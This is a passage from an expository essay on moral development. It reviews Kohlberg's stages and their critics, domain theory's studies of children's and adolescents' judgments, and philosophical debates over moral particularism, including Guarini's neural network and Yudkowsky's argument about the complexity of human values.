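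This is good evidence that these boys' reasoning changed in a particular order. It is weaker evidence about the ages at which it changed, because under the older scoring stage 4 was already dominant by 16. Using different boys to develop and test the manual somewhat reduced the risk of tailoring it to the results. But the sample was all male and came from one city and one generation, and Kohlberg had revised the scoring after seeing the earlier version's results.

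Kohlberg also expected each person to reason at one stage about everything. Across nine dilemmas, people gave answers at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Dawson found that the answers of people who averaged stage 1 or 2 were spread over a full stage, while those of people who averaged stage 3, 4 or 5 were spread over 0.60 to 0.85 of a stage. Reasoning may become slightly more uniform as it develops, or Kohlberg's criteria may be less reliable at the bottom of the scale.

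Stage 6, the highest, caused the most difficulty. Kohlberg had been scoring some people at this stage, but he and other researchers couldn't find anyone who consistently reasoned that way. He also decided that his dilemmas couldn't distinguish stage 6 from stage 5. He took stage 6 out of the manual, kept it as a "theoretical stage", and scored all postconventional answers as stage 5.

As a result, the interview could not detect reasoning from a single principle. Stage 5 reasoning combines at least two commitments that can conflict, one to basic rights and one to making and changing laws democratically. The young man who wanted Heinz to save even a stranger had reached this stage, the highest one scored, and he was balancing morality against the law. He said that the judge should give morality more weight but still uphold the law by punishing Heinz lightly.

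### Care and village life

Carol Gilligan, who worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had derived his stages entirely from interviews with males. She argued that women's moral thinking centres on care, relationships and the details of real situations. A scale that ends in impartial justice would leave many women at stage 3, however much their thinking kept developing. To trace that development, she interviewed women who were deciding whether to have an abortion. She described a movement from conventional ideas about responsibility towards ideas the women had worked out for themselves.

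Gilligan's claim about scores is poorly supported, since Macmillan finds little evidence that men and women differ on Kohlberg's stages. Women do focus slightly more on care, especially when they describe dilemmas from their own lives. Her proposal matters more for the end point of moral development. If justice and care develop along separate lines, a mature person would have to integrate them, and she suggested that this might be a major task of adult life. Kohlberg's scale can't show whether people do this, because its stages lead towards justice alone.

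Kohlberg also claimed that his sequence was universal. Researchers have used his interview in countries including Mexico, Taiwan, Turkey, Kenya and India, and people there seem to go through the stages in order, although most of these studies compared different people at different ages. The highest stage people reach varies widely. Most urban middle-class adults in the United States reach stage 4, and results from cities in other countries are fairly similar. In isolated villages, researchers rarely find an adult beyond stage 3.

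Kohlberg's explanation was that care and empathy work well enough where everyone knows everyone else. People who move to a city find that these norms have little effect on strangers, and begin to see the need for law. Critics reply that villagers may continue to develop in ways his scale doesn't measure. In many societies, preserving harmony and respecting elders matter more than individual rights. Both explanations make the later stages look more like something people learn from living among strangers under formal institutions than like the natural end of moral growth.

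Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, accept a version of this. They call the morality of laws and institutions "macromorality" and the morality of everyday dealings with other people "micromorality", and they think Kohlberg's theory is most useful for the first. People admire impartiality in a judge and partisan loyalty in a friend. Someone who develops both acquires two standards that can conflict, and an interview about Heinz will probably bring out mainly one.

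### From a staircase to shifting mixtures

Another worry is that Kohlberg's interview measures eloquence. People get credit only for reasoning they can explain and defend, but psychologists have found that experts often can't explain how they solve problems in their own field. Rest and colleagues also noticed that interviewees tend to sound like whichever theorist reports the interview, with Kohlberg's sounding like Rawls and Gilligan's like feminists.

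Rest had developed an alternative in the 1970s, the Defining Issues Test. It presents moral dilemmas with a list of issues that might bear on each. People rate how important each issue is and rank the most important ones. The issues are fragments of arguments, usually phrased as questions, so people have to supply the rest of the reasoning. Recognising an argument is easier than producing one, and postconventional thinking shows up more often on this test than in interviews.

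The test has the opposite weakness. Rest and colleagues assume that people give low ratings to items that make no sense to them, but in Rest's own early experiment, adolescents preferred arguments they did not fully understand. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (2001), Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to rank statements by moral sophistication. Overall, the students' rankings followed the order of Kohlberg's stages. This supports the hierarchy, but it also shows that people can recognise what sounds advanced, which isn't the same as reasoning that way.

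Rest and colleagues replaced the stages with three schemas, meaning general patterns of knowledge that people use to interpret new situations:

- **Personal interest** considers what each person in the dilemma stands to gain or lose, including those the actor loves (roughly stages 2 and 3).
- **Maintaining norms** considers what keeps society orderly (stage 4).
- **Postconventional thinking** judges laws and customs by ideals that people can share and debate (stages 5 and 6).

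Most people use a mixture, and development changes the proportions. Instead of climbing a staircase, a person comes to rely less on simpler schemas and more on complex ones. (Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, goes further and denies that moral thinking grows out of conventional thinking at all.)

The order of the schemas has reasonable support. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order of the stages in people's answers fitted the theory well. However, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier study with 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence of an order. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but Hofmann and colleagues recruited more representative adults than the earlier study had, so the order may be less clear in the general population.

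*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reports that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores in large samples ranging from junior high school to PhD level. Students made large gains between their first and final years of college. Age contributes to the link with education, since the more educated people in these samples tend to be older. A ten-year study also found gains among people who did not go to college. Sex explains less than 0.5% of the variation. Verbal ability does not account for the test's results either, which partly answers the worry about eloquence.

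People who rely mainly on one schema find the dilemmas easier and answer more consistently than those who draw on all three. This holds whichever schema they favour, so ease of judgment is a poor sign of moral maturity. A quick, confident answer may come from someone who thinks only about personal interests or from someone with settled ideals.

Rest and colleagues kept Kohlberg's view of the direction of moral growth but dropped his claim that it leads to a single principle. Their postconventional schema covers followers of Rawls, libertarians, communitarians and utilitarians, provided they offer ideals that others can share and test. Two people with top scores may therefore disagree about the basic principle of morality, or may each have several.

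The evidence supports a broad movement from personal interests to the needs of society, and in some people to ideals for judging society. No study described here shows people converging on one principle at the end. Rest and colleagues point out that moral philosophers haven't converged either. They cite the experience of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who served on a US commission on research with human subjects. The commission's eleven members could agree about particular cases, but not about which principles justified their verdicts.

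## Domain theory: growth as weighing more considerations

Kohlberg thought that people separate morality from social convention slowly, and that most never finish. In the 1970s Elliot Turiel studied the last step, from defending the social order (stage 4) to judging it by moral standards (stage 5). Nucci and Turiel (2009) write in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* that, unexpectedly, separating morality from convention did not explain this step, and children as young as four could already tell the two apart.

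Domain theory grew out of these findings and reverses Kohlberg's order. In this theory, people make the distinction early, and most later growth is in "coordination", its term for weighing conflicting concerns. If the theory is right, nobody starts with a single undivided morality.

### What a teacher's permission can change

To find out whether a child sees a rule as moral or conventional, Turiel and his colleagues tell a short story about someone who breaks it. One child pushes another off a swing, for example, or comes to school in pyjamas. They ask whether this was wrong, and then ask further questions:

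- Would it be all right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it?
- Would it be all right at another school, or in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

Most children say that pushing would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine with the teacher's permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer this way by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that three- and four-year-olds typically condemn hitting even when adults have permitted it. This is strong evidence against Kohlberg's claim that small children think an act is wrong only if it gets punished.

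He may still have been right that the distinction becomes clearer with age. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* found that adolescents were more likely than younger children to see conventional rules as easier to break than moral ones, although the age effects were small.

Turiel and Nucci added a third domain, for matters that people regard as their own business.

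| Domain | What it covers | Example | What permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Welfare, fairness and rights | Pushing someone off a swing | Nothing; it is still wrong |
| Conventional | Rules that help a group run smoothly | Calling a teacher by her first name | It becomes acceptable |
| Personal | Privacy and individual choice | Choosing one's friends | Nobody needs to give it |

Critics have accused domain theorists of treating these distinctions as inborn. Nucci and Turiel reply that children have a great deal of social experience in their first four years. On their account, children build each domain from a different kind of social experience. A child who sees someone fall off a swing can see the harm, but nothing about a first name shows why a teacher might object to being called by it.

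### The banknote at eight, fourteen and sixteen

The story of the man who drops a banknote on a bus comes from research by Nucci and Turiel, who published early results in 2009 and the full report, with Roded, in 2017. They interviewed 167 people aged 8 to 17 about three kinds of act: hitting someone, keeping dropped money, and failing to help a child who is hurt. In some versions of the stories, but not all, doing the right thing conflicted with something the main character wanted or with the needs of a third person. The other child could be an ordinary boy or girl, someone who had recently teased the main character, or someone vulnerable, for instance because of a disability.

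Age made little difference when nothing conflicted with doing right. Virtually everyone condemned unprovoked hitting, and nearly everyone thought it wrong to walk past an injured child when stopping required no sacrifice.

The scenario about money was harder to judge. The main character is $10 short of what an outing with friends will cost, and another passenger drops a $10 note without noticing. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* how many people thought the character had a right to keep the note.

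| Age | Said there was a right to keep the money | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | It belongs to someone else, so keeping it is stealing. |
| 11 | 23% | Much the same, with more doubt |
| 14 | 49% | Nobody took it from anyone, and what to do with it is a personal choice. |
| 16 | 15% | It isn't like burglary, but you know whose money it is, so it is still stealing. |

(The 2009 report, which appeared while the research was still under way, put the figure for 14-year-olds at more than half.)

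Opinions about helping followed a similar curve. When helping required a sacrifice, 14-year-olds were less than half as likely as the youngest and oldest groups to say that the character was obligated to help. Opinions about hitting varied less with age. At least half of every age group accepted a right to hit back in self-defence, but the proportion was highest between 10 and 14.

Nucci and Turiel explain the dip by two changes that happen together. Young adolescents notice more about a situation, such as that the note fell by itself. They also treat more of life as their own business, and tend to confuse having a choice with having a moral right. One 14-year-old boy thought anyone could take the money because it was "in nowhere land". Selfishness alone doesn't explain his age group's answers, because nearly everyone of every age wanted to return the money when the passenger had a disability.

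*Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, by Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley, gives the full report's names for the three levels of reasoning. The youngest children reason in a "straightforward", one-dimensional way. Young adolescents see several dimensions but cannot coordinate them, while older adolescents can.

Verdicts alone would therefore suggest that children start out honest, become less so, and recover. But their reasons show that the 8-year-old applies one consideration, the 14-year-old struggles with several, and the 16-year-old resolves them. The 8-year-old and the 16-year-old agree about the money, but only the 16-year-old can explain to a 14-year-old what is wrong with the argument about nowhere land.

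However, it isn't clear that the number of considerations keeps rising after 14, although people clearly get better at integrating them between 14 and 16. The 2009 report quotes the oldest group to illustrate their reasoning but doesn't count the reasons people gave. One 17-year-old distinguished between keeping the note and breaking into a house, then called both stealing. This is coordination, since she acknowledged the difference and explained why it didn't matter. It also looks like what Ngo calls systematization, because she brought a puzzling new case under a broad, familiar concept.

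The 14-year-olds' judgments would be the hardest to predict. For most 8-year-olds, a forecaster needs to know only that the money belongs to someone else. Fourteen-year-olds answer the two versions very differently, so it also helps a great deal to know whether the owner is vulnerable. This matters less by 16, when most people deny the right in either case. So the number of dimensions needed to predict these judgments seems to rise and then fall with age, at least for this story.

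Adolescents also weigh moral concerns against conventional ones. In an experiment that Lapsley and colleagues describe, children and adolescents thought it was wrong to keep a boy out of ballet because he was a boy. When two children wanted the last place in a group, adolescents became more willing to exclude one of them so that the group would work well.

The curve might partly reflect American ideas about personal freedom. Ye and colleagues gave a questionnaire with the same 27 scenarios to 605 pupils in grades 7 to 9 in the city of Nanjing and a rural county in Jiangxi. Older pupils were more likely to claim a right to keep the money or not to help, which fits the downward half of the curve. But almost all pupils at every age denied any right to keep an ordinary passenger's money. Most thought people have a right not to help, which Ye and colleagues connect with frequent reports of people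 pretending to need help and then extorting money from the helper. Support for a right to hit fell with age.

The Chinese pupils were too young to show whether judgments recover at 16, and the questionnaire did not ask for reasons. The results suggest that personal claims grow stronger in early adolescence in both countries, and that culture affects which acts people regard as personal. The American pattern may also change after 17, since Nucci and Turiel cite other researchers who found that helping declined again in the early twenties.

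### Hurting a friend to prevent something worse

Coordination should matter most when every option harms someone. In *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood*, Jambon and Smetana interviewed 76 American children aged 5 to 11 about such cases. In one story, a child is about to shake an inexperienced climber out of a tall tree. A friend asks the child to stop, fails, and has no time to fetch help. The friend then hits the child in the version told to half of the participants, and calls the child a bad name in the version told to the rest. Either way, the child runs home crying and the climber is safe. In two similar stories, the friend prevents a fall from a roof or a ducking in deep water. In a fourth story, included for comparison, a child hurts someone to get a turn on a swing.

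The children rated how bad each act was from 0 (acceptable) to 2 (very bad). The protective acts averaged 1.08, and this rating fell by 0.17 with each additional year of age. Older children also wanted less punishment for the protector. But they had not become more tolerant of harm in general, since the selfish act averaged 1.71 and age made no significant difference to that rating.

Jambon and Smetana then counted answers that weighed both sides, such as a remark that hitting is bad but sometimes all right if it stops someone from shaking the tree. Only 16% of answers about the protective acts did this. The share rose by about 8 percentage points with each year of age among children who heard about name-calling, but didn't rise among those who heard about hitting.

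Yet older children forgave hitting about as readily as name-calling. They judged hitting more leniently than younger children did, but without using more of the kind of reasoning that domain theory treats as central to moral growth. Jambon and Smetana suggest that older children saw name-calling as a deliberately milder way to stop the friend, which made the good intention more obvious. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

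Whether children thought the protector would approve of his or her own action predicted forgiveness better. Children who thought so were more forgiving, even after controlling for age and for whether they thought the protector meant harm. Taking the protector's point of view did not by itself make children more likely to mention both sides. Some of the growth in this study therefore came from understanding other people better, and less of it from adding up competing reasons.

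The children's reasons also shifted with age rather than simply growing in number. Older children mentioned the protector's good intentions more often than younger ones did, at least in the name-calling stories, and mentioned less often the harm the protector did. Children of all ages mentioned the danger from the other child about equally often. The study is small and compares different children at one time, so its results for hitting and name-calling need repeating.

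### From broken mirrors to bad intentions

Stories like Piaget's about broken cups can also show whether children add a consideration or replace one. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) told two stories to each of 293 children aged 4 to 8 at a Boston museum. In one, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and accidentally breaks his mother's mirror. In the other, a boy tries to break the mirror, but the ball lands in the box. The children decided whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

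Between the ages of 4 and 8, condemnation of the accident fell by about 40 percentage points, while condemnation of the failed attempt rose by about 20 points overall. But when Cushman and colleagues looked only at the first story each child heard, about 70% of children at every age condemned the failed attempt. So children mainly learned that a good intention can excuse a bad result.

They also began to separate two questions. Taking all ages together, and only each child's first answer, the results were:

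| Story | Called the boy naughty | Wanted him punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

Children's judgments of naughtiness depended more on what the boy meant to do, and their judgments about punishment depended more on what happened. The sum of the two gaps in each age group measures how far children distinguished the two questions. It was zero at age 4, 26 points at 5, 36 at 6, 42 at 7 and 46 at 8.

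This is differentiation in the strict sense, because children came to give separate answers to questions they had treated as one. Adults still consider outcomes too. They judge two reckless drivers differently if one hits a tree and the other hits a person, though only luck separates the two cases. Piaget thought that judging by intentions replaced judging by outcomes, but on Cushman and colleagues' account, people keep both and must settle conflicts between them.

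### Whether values change or only the ability to use them

As children grow up, they might care about the same things throughout but get better at keeping them in mind. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, argue for this starting with evidence from babies. In a puppet experiment, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help, even if it failed, to one that got in the way. They had no preference between a successful helper and a failed one. If babies already judge by intentions, preschool children presumably understand intentions too.

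Margoni and Surian argue that preschoolers lack executive function, the set of mental skills for holding back a first response and switching to another. A broken mirror attracts attention, and a four-year-old who has to answer an adult's question may be unable to ignore the damage.

Cushman and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. If children only needed more self-control or a better understanding of other minds, their answers about naughtiness and punishment should change together. In answers to the first story, changes in whether children called the boy naughty statistically accounted for 75% of the link between age and punishing him for the accident. Changes in punishment accounted for only 28% of the link between age and calling him naughty. The order of the questions had a similarly one-sided effect. Only 30% of children wanted to punish the boy for the accident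 if they had just said whether he was naughty, compared with 52% of those who answered about punishment first. Answering about punishment first had little effect on whether they called him naughty.

These results favour a change in moral concepts, though they don't establish it. Cushman and colleagues tested each child only once, so they could not watch a new idea of naughtiness appear and then alter the same child's views on punishment. They also discarded 28% of the four-year-olds' answers because those children had misunderstood the story. Margoni and Surian's opposing argument depends on treating a baby's choice of puppet as an early moral evaluation. Cushman and colleagues suggest that a baby might react against bad acts without understanding that the lack of a bad intention excuses an accident.

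The same doubt applies to the banknote. Jambon and Smetana describe coordination as a general ability that grows through childhood and adolescence, so a 16-year-old may reason in a more complex way than an 8-year-old while wanting the same things for their own sake. Interviews about imaginary characters cannot show whether motives change along with reasoning. Smith and colleagues' sticker-sharing study gives some reason to think they do, because self-control did not explain why older children gave more.

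### Equal shares, effort and luck

Sharing involves several ideas of fairness that can conflict. Suppose two children earn 60 coins between them, one by finishing 40 tasks and the other by finishing 20. An equal split gives each child 30 coins, while rewarding effort gives them 40 and 20. If both children had finished 40 tasks but the second happened to be paid less per task, rewarding effort would also give them 30 each. Someone who cares about efficiency might divide the coins differently again. If every coin given to one child doubled, giving that child everything would produce the largest total.

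In *Fairness and the Development of Inequality Acceptance* (2010), Ingvild Almås and colleagues studied how Norwegian schoolchildren divided money they had earned. As children entered adolescence, they increasingly accepted inequalities that reflected what each person had achieved, but not those that came from luck. Efficiency began to matter mainly in late adolescence.

Moving from equality to merit makes a person's choices depend on more facts. A forecaster needs only the total to predict what someone who always divides equally will do, but for someone who rewards effort, the forecaster must also know what each person did and how much of the difference was luck. The move doesn't necessarily give the person more terminal values, since one idea of fairness may have replaced another. But a person who still values equal shares while rewarding effort has more values to balance.

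Younger children may weigh more considerations than this sequence implies. According to *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, even young children try to balance equality, merit and need when they distribute things among others. Nucci and Turiel, however, cite earlier work in which young children struggled whenever more than one person's needs were at stake. Children may therefore want to respect several claims before they know how to.

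Older children do not always share differently from younger ones. Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values* describes an experiment in which groups of three, aged 8 to 18, decided how much of their money to share with another trio. The researchers found no age trend in sharing. The textbook uses the case to illustrate how children use their intellectual abilities to justify what they do, so a richer explanation is not proof of a richer motive.

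### Harm that adults excuse

Domain theory requires the distinction between morality and convention to hold for adults as well as for four-year-olds. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) objected that nearly all the evidence about harm came from schoolyard acts such as pulling hair. They noted that one researcher had used such examples even with psychopathic murderers in prison.

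Kelly and colleagues put harsher cases to 1,635 adults in an online survey. In one, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. In the paired case, an officer does the same on an American ship in 2004. Other pairs, such as one about a teacher spanking a pupil, varied whether someone in authority had allowed the act. If people treat harm as wrong everywhere and regardless of permission, these changes should make no difference. The responses did not fit that pattern, which is familiar from schoolyard cases.

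A later study by Fessler, Barrett and others also found large departures from that pattern. Critics have challenged the methods and analysis of both studies, and the dispute is open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Domain theorists could answer that whipping a sailor involves discipline and the authority of officers as well as harm, so adults may be coordinating moral and conventional concerns. This would make adult judgment more complex than a four-year-old's, as the theory predicts. But almost any exception could then count as coordination. To test the reply, researchers would have to check whether people who excuse the whipping in the past mention the competing concerns or just don't think it was wrong.

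The opposite challenge is that many people moralise acts that harm nobody. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a serious moral wrong for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people there believed fish would stimulate her sexual appetite, which might lead her to have sex and offend her husband's spirit, causing great suffering. On this reading, the Indian participants and Shweder's American ones both care about harm but disagree about what causes it.

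If so, a long list of moral rules may rest on few terminal values and many beliefs about the world. But the reply doesn't cover every case. Haidt surveyed people in Brazil and the United States about acts meant to be harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it, and also asked them whether anyone was hurt. Some groups still judged these acts morally wrong.

### A sequence without Kohlberg's final stage

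Defenders of Kohlberg object instead that if four-year-olds and adults draw the same distinctions, domain theory explains little about how morality develops. One critic, Orlando Lourenço, concluded that psychologists should keep Piaget's and Kohlberg's sequences. Nucci and Turiel answer that having no complete alternative is a poor reason to accept a sequence that young children's judgments contradict.

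They also suggest, as a compromise, that Kohlberg's stages may roughly describe how people of different ages coordinate moral and other concerns in the kind of dilemma he used. Heinz has to consider life, property, law and marriage all at once, so answers about him could change in an orderly way with age even if people already understood what morality is. The large studies that support Kohlberg's order fit this reading. So does Rest and colleagues' distinction between the morality of institutions and that of everyday dealings, since a child can understand why pushing is wrong long before understanding what a legal system is for.

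Nucci (2016), in *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education*, describes how ideas about convention change with age. At 10 to 12, children think people should follow rules because those in charge made them to keep order. At 12 to 14, many dismiss conventions as merely the demands of authority. By 14 to 16, they see that a convention can be arbitrary and still help society function. Here too, young adolescents reject something that both younger and older people accept, and the older group has a better reason for accepting it.

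Nucci doubts that the structure of moral thinking changes much after adolescence. His account predicts that the ability to coordinate concerns will level off at around 17, while people continue to apply it to a wider range of situations. He also expects adults to revise their views of social practices by arguing with others. He sees postconventional thinking as a willingness to judge society by moral standards, something children can do in simple cases. Nobody can fully judge a society alone, because people with power will miss some of the injustices suffered by those without it.

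Research on lying gives some support to the second half of this prediction. Nucci and Turiel describe a study in which teenagers judged lies told to parents. Almost all accepted lying to avoid obeying a parent who demanded something immoral, such as racial discrimination. The 16- and 17-year-olds were more willing than the 12- and 13-year-olds to accept lies that protected a personal choice.

In a second study, college students and older married adults judged spouses who lied about doing something their partner objected to. Almost everyone accepted a lie that allowed someone to attend Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. The other situations included keeping a secret bank account and seeing a friend, and in some of them the older adults were more tolerant of the lie than the students. Experience of marriage may have taught them how much can depend on such a lie. They also grew up at an earlier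 time, when a wife without her own money may have had more reason to hide some.

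## The view that mature moral judgment cannot be reduced to principles

Domain theorists say that people get better at weighing conflicting concerns, but this leaves open whether good weighing follows a rule. A wise adult might use a formula she could write down, or she might have to judge each case afresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces the second idea to Aristotle, who thought that generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part. If that is true of every such generalisation, moral growth can't consist of finding one that always holds.

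### Seven duties and no ranking

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of "prima facie duties". Each duty always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, although something else may outweigh it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) lists seven, none of which always takes priority: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving one's own character, and not harming people.

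Sidgwick thought that people who break a promise in order to help someone in distress are tacitly weighing welfare. Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, disagreed, holding that they see helping as "more of a duty" in those circumstances, without working out which act does more good. He added that if keeping a promise and helping somebody else would produce equal good, he wouldn't hesitate to keep the promise. If welfare were all that mattered, he would have no reason to prefer either act, so the promise must count for something in itself.

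A utilitarian could reply that Ross's confidence comes from a useful upbringing and proves nothing. They therefore disagree about whether firm convictions are evidence. Ross treated them as the data of ethics. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he wanted a theory to fit the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people even if that made it less simple. When convictions clashed, he would keep the ones that stood up better to reflection. He would therefore give up a value only if reflection had weakened the conviction behind it, not to make the theory neater. But his data came from a narrow group, and Haidt's survey found sharp moral disagreements between social classes.

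### What a kind person knows

Ross thought people could list duties, though not rank them. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) doubts that any set of rules could capture what a good person knows.

John McDowell begins with the example of kindness. A kind person notices other people's feelings and responds to them. But sometimes sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights, and a truly kind person has to see that the rights matter more in that case. So nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell extends the argument to all the virtues and concludes that they are aspects of "a single complex sensitivity" to what a situation requires. A person who has this sensitivity has thoroughly integrated her concerns without reducing them to anything simpler.

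McDowell expects that if a virtuous person tried to write her moral knowledge down as a code, however subtle, cases would turn up where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because her view never fitted a formula.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that someone who judges without fixed principles isn't necessarily making up her morality as she goes along. A man learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. After 1000 he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the ordinary rule and his strange one. We are confident that most pupils will write 1002, and McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. If even arithmetic relies on such a sense, moral judgment can rely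 on it too without being arbitrary.

McDowell's argument removes an objection to uncodified judgment, but it doesn't prove that moral judgment can't be codified. He mostly treats that claim as obvious to an unprejudiced reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his point about rules seems to apply wherever people use concepts. Followers of Kant could then accept his point and keep their principle, since the principle would be no worse off than the rules of logic.

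McDowell's account of motivation matters more for the question of growth. A courageous person cares about staying alive, but when courage requires her to stand firm, she doesn't see the danger as a reason to run. The situation has "silenced" that reason. Someone who is still tempted to run but stands firm shows only self-control. Similarly, a good person who learns that a friend is in trouble may skip a party to comfort them, because the friend's trouble stands out as what matters. The woman on the bus might be like this, if everything she has learned about how to live determined which single reason came to mind.

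### Reasons that change sides

Ross believed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that any feature must count the same way everywhere. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts Dancy's suggestion that this changes if the book turns out to be stolen. Ross could say that the reason to return it still exists but is outweighed, whereas Dancy thinks that reason no longer exists.

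Some features can even make one situation better and another worse. Pleasure usually makes an event better, but Levine points out in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* that taking pleasure in watching another person suffer makes things worse, even if the pleasure has no effect on the sufferer.

A forecaster who gave pleasure a fixed positive weight would get the cruel spectator wrong. The formula needs a further term:

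score = *a* × (pleasure) − *c* × (pleasure taken in someone's pain)

Here *c* is larger than *a*, so cruel pleasure lowers the total. If features could interact in every possible way, there would soon be too many such corrections to manage. Twenty features, each present or absent, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million. If the verdict on each combination could not be predicted from the others, no summary would be shorter than the full list of verdicts.

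The spectator example, however, required only one extra term, which is why many defenders of principles accept Dancy's examples but reject his conclusion. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. Happiness then matters in some contexts and not in others, but a rule determines which. Other defenders build the exception into the reason, so that having borrowed the book from its rightful owner always counts in favour of returning it. Critics worry that reasons this specific would seldom apply twice. Dancy's cases show that considerations interact in mature judgment, but not how many interactions there are. If there are only a few, a short list of principles could cover them.

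### Learning from a finite number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offered the most important reply to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the way ordinary facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we decide it was right. When we discover that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first opinion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

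1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, then, one could describe all the right acts without using moral words.
2. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply the words to new cases.
3. If the right acts had nothing in common under those descriptions, the examples would carry no information about the next case. A child could memorise them but could not go on.
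4. People do go on, so some pattern must connect the right acts. Anyone who has learned the pattern has grasped a principle, whether or not they can state it.

They also argue that a word applies to things because of what those things are like, so something must unite the acts that we call right. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds neither argument compelling. He defends the particularist claim that right acts are "shapeless", meaning that no pattern unites them when we describe them in non-moral terms.

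Dancy had already answered a version of the charge about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He agreed for the sake of argument that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that only a believer in principles could accept that the instances are similar. McDowell gives a reason to agree with Dancy. A pupil sees a few examples of what to do and hears some talk about why. It would be astonishing if she worked out a hidden formula from so little. Her success is less mysterious if the examples sharpen a sense of similarity she already shares with her teachers. On this view, right acts do have something in common, but only someone with human concerns can see it.

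This answer explains how learning might work, but it still implies that moral judgment follows some pattern, however hard to describe, because a person's sense of similarity depends on a finite brain that responds to facts about each case. Whether the pattern is short remains in dispute, and the argument from learning does not show that it is.

People can learn a system of rules even when it would take a very long book to describe. Small children pick up most of English grammar from examples, but a full reference grammar of English runs to well over a thousand pages. Adults notice a grammatical mistake at once and often can't say which rule it broke, so we can't tell from the speed of a judgment whether there are rules behind it.

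A few examples can teach a long pattern if the learner starts with few enough candidates. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can single out one pattern from at most 2²⁰ candidates, however long each pattern is. If human nature and upbringing have already ruled out most possibilities, a handful of cases may be enough to teach someone a morality that would take a book to write down. A being without that background would learn very little from the same cases.

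Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical connections as they learn from examples, might acquire moral distinctions without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small network to explore this idea. Each case described Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, with one of several motives and consequences. He trained the network on 59 cases marked as permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 more. Although he gave it no moral rules and no information about which cases were alike, it arranged the cases internally so that the permissible ones were neatly separated from the others.

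Although that looks like support for Dancy, Guarini argues that each feature in the network pushes the verdict in a constant direction, with a strength that varies by context. This is closer to Ross's view than to Dancy's. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* applies a useful test to such models: whether a standard is "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. Guarini's network was almost certain to pass that test because its cases had so few ingredients. It shows that a system can learn moral classifications without anyone stating a rule, but not how long a description of adult morality would be.

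### A thousand separate drives

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different, evolutionary reason to expect complexity. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he observes that natural selection favours genes for only one thing, the number of copies they leave. To want exactly this, an animal would have to understand it, and none did until very recently. Evolution instead produced animals that enjoyed things that tended to lead to descendants, such as fatty food, sex, alliances and helping siblings. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. Evolution could not replace these drives with a single goal. People therefore have "a thousand shards of desire", and they use contraception and listen to Bach without asking whether doing so spreads their genes.

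*Complexity of value* concludes that we have no reason to expect these ends to reduce to one another. Losing just one of them could be disastrous. People who kept every value except novelty might fill the future with repetitions of a single best experience.

Yudkowsky's story also weakens one argument for simpler values, that a principle should replace a whole set of values if it explains them all, as Sidgwick thought utility does. Reproductive success explains many human desires, yet people who learn this don't start wanting it above everything else. The comparison is imperfect, because people already care about welfare and never cared about copies of genes.

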